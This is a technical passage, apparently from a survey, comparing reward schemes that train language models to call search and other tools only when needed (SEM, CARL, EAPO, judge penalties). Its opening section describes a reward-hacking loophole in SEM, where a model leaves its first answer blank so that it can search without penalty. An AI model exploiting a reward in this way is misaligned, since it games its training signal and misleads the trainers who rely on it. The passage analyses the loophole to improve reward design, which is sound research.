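*SEM* (Sha, Cui and Wang, 2025) uses a single rollout to judge whether a question needed a search. The model writes a first answer and may then search and write a second. If the first answer is right, searching after it reduces the reward to zero. If the first answer is wrong, the reward depends on the answer after the search.

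The rule has a loophole because a blank first answer counts as wrong, so the model can leave it blank and then search without penalty. Suppose the model has a 70% chance of being right without searching and a 90% chance after a search. Answering and stopping earns an average reward of 0.70. Answering and then checking earns at most 0.30, because a check forfeits the reward whenever the first answer was right. Leaving the answer blank and searching earns 0.90. In the paper's example of a successful search, the first answer is blank.

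Half of the training questions came from MuSiQue and half from MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, most of which the model can answer from memory. After training, Qwen2.5-7B searched on 97% of MuSiQue questions and 2% of MMLU questions. Its accuracy was 15.6% on MuSiQue and 70.9% on MMLU. The baseline, trained with ReSearch's reward, was weak because training became unstable on this mixture and produced a model that almost never searched.

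The model may have learned to recognize the type of question rather than whether it knows the answer. It searched on 97.5% of HotpotQA questions, but *Knowing When to Ask* (Kumar, Wu and Suley, 2026) found that its base model could answer about 24% of them without tools in at least one of five attempts. The trained model must have searched on most of those too.

### Asking a judge about each call

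A controlled experiment shows that a model can easily learn to call tools based on how a question looks. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on 500 factual questions and 500 mathematics problems, with web search and Python available. In each run they added a meaningless cue to all the questions of one kind, such as a label resembling a web-index entry on the factual questions or a Python notebook header on the mathematics problems. They then put the same cue on questions of the other kind. On grade-school mathematics problems, the index label raised the search rate from 0.9% to 40.1%.

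The effect was clear when at least 80% of the examples fitted the pattern and almost vanished at 70%. It appeared for search, which the model was learning to use well, but not for Python, where its mathematics scores barely improved. A mixture like SEM's, in which a question's format almost perfectly predicts whether search helps, could plausibly have the same effect.

To counter this, Yang and colleagues had GPT-5 Nano judge every call. They gave it the question, the tool and the input, and asked whether a competent model could answer correctly without that tool. Each call judged unnecessary received a penalty of 0.5. Searches caused by the cues fell to between 0% and 0.3%, and with the index label in place, accuracy on grade-school problems rose from 83.0% to 92.8%.

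The results with the judge cover only mathematics, where no search was needed, so they don't show whether the model still made useful searches on factual questions. Each run lasted just 30 steps and used one random seed.

The penalty applies whether or not the answer is correct, so a correct answer after three unnecessary calls earns −0.5, less than a wrong answer with no unnecessary calls. The judge also uses a hypothetical competent model as its standard, and that model may be able to answer without a search when a 7-billion-parameter model cannot. The smaller model would then lose half the reward for a correct answer by making a search it needed.

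The judge can also be too lenient. Its instructions are to decide whether the question needs the tool at some point, and to ignore whether the particular input is reasonable. If a question needs one search, ten near-identical searches could all pass. This reward is therefore better at stopping calls to the wrong kind of tool than at reducing repeated calls.

### Valuing each decision instead of pricing calls

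CARL (competence-aware reinforcement learning), the method of Kumar and colleagues, puts no price on calls. It trains a second output of the model, called a critic, to estimate the chance of a correct final answer at each point where a call begins or ends. The advantage of each step is the change in that estimate:

advantage = estimate after the step − estimate before it

After the last step, the actual result (1 or 0) replaces the estimate. Suppose the estimate starts at 0.20. A search raises it to 0.55, and the model's summary of the results raises it to 0.85. The search gets +0.35, the summary +0.30 and the correct final answer +0.15. If the model had misread the results and its summary had lowered the estimate to 0.30, the summary would have got −0.25 and the search would still have got +0.35. GRPO would have given every part of the rollout the same advantage.

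On a question the model can already answer, the estimate might be 0.90 both before and after a search, so the search gets no credit. The next table compares CARL with Search-R1 on three search-based question sets, using Qwen2.5-7B and PPO.

| | Search-R1 | CARL |
|---|---|---|
| Used a tool, answerable alone | 82.6% | 38.6% |
| Accuracy, answerable alone | 77.2% | 87.0% |
| Used a tool, tools needed | 95.4% | 97.8% |

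Needless calls fell by more than half with little loss of necessary ones, which is the pattern a trainer wants. Tool use on the answerable questions rose early in training and then settled near 39%, whereas in Search-R1 it kept climbing. Without a schedule, CARL thus first learned to use its tools and then learned to select among calls.

The accuracy gain could also come from CARL replacing raw search results with the model's own short summary. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison with Search-R1 does not isolate the effect of how CARL assigns credit.

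CARL is limited by its lack of a per-call penalty. When a call neither helps nor harms the answer, calling and answering directly both have an average advantage of zero, provided the estimates are accurate, so training does not favour answering directly. CARL probably removed so many calls because searching on familiar questions sometimes spoiled the answer. A trainer who also wants to remove harmless but wasteful calls would have to add a small per-call penalty.

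### Costs and misjudgments compared with a warm-up

A linear warm-up requires three settings, a pilot run, and regular tests of the gain per call. It doesn't involve estimating whether each question needs a call, so it avoids errors in that estimate, but at full strength it penalises necessary calls as much as unnecessary ones.

HDPO and SlimSearcher's reward need no extra rollouts because they reuse the group that GRPO already generates. They work poorly when every correct rollout in a group makes the same needless call. EAPO addresses this by using 2 of its 16 rollouts to attempt the question without tools. These rollouts don't wait for tool responses, and training converged about as fast as with other methods in the paper's experiments. However, two attempts are a small sample. If the model answers a question correctly half the time without tools, both attempts fail in a quarter of groups.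 Unless another rollout in such a group answers correctly without tools, EAPO treats the least tool use among the correct rollouts as necessary.

Using a judge takes more compute. The cue experiments used 512 rollouts per step, so if each rollout contained one tool call, the judge would make over 15,000 judgments in 30 steps. Because the judgment should depend on the question and the tool but not on the call's input, a trainer could store one judgment for each question-tool pair, or 2,000 for the whole training set.

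CARL needs the most preparation. Before the main training, the critic has to learn from rollouts with and without tools. Kumar and colleagues also call this a warm-up, but it trains the critic's estimates and does not involve a rising penalty. Without this step, accuracy on HotpotQA was about nine points lower. Each tool call also requires two more estimates from the critic.

### What the user can change later

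β, λ and the efficiency weight all act during training, so a user who later faces higher search fees cannot simply turn them up. Instructions in the prompt are a poor substitute. Xie and colleagues told an existing research agent, Tongyi-DeepResearch, to avoid repetition and limit its calls. The number of calls fell by between 0% and 12% on four tests, and accuracy fell by 0.9 to 3.7 points on all of them. After their full training, the same agent made 17% to 58% fewer calls and was more accurate on every test.

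CARL makes tool use easier to adjust after training. Its critic estimates the chance of success before the model begins, and Kumar and colleagues suggest using that estimate to route questions. For example, a user could allow tools only when the estimate is below 0.8, and lower the threshold when searches become expensive. In 93% of comparisons for 7-billion-parameter models, the estimate was higher for a question the model could answer alone than for one it could not. The figure was 85% for the 3-billion-parameter model, so routing its questions by a threshold would be less accurate.

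The trainer could also state a call budget in each training prompt, vary it from question to question, and penalize only the calls beyond it. The user could then choose the budget for each request. To check that the model had learned to follow the budget, the trainer would test the same questions with different budgets, such as 0, 2 and 8 calls. Accuracy should rise with the budget on questions that need tools, and the model should leave calls unused on those that don't. If the model uses all the calls it is allowed whatever the question, it is treating the budget as a target, and the reward also needs a small penalty for calls within the budget.

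### The untested comparison with a schedule

None of the seven methods was tested against a penalty that rises on a schedule. Most comparisons used training with no tool penalty. *LightSearcher* did include OTC-PO, which made fewer searches but was less accurate. However, OTC-PO's penalty applied from the start. The claims that EAPO and HDPO make a schedule unnecessary therefore rest on their formulas.

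The two approaches can be combined. In EAPO, a trainer could raise β gradually from 0 to its final value to give the model time to learn its tools, even on questions it can already half answer. After the ramp ends, the difficulty term would still keep the penalty low on hard questions. Adding this version and ordinary EAPO to the three-way test proposed earlier would show whether the schedule still helps when the reward already depends on how much a question needs tool calls.
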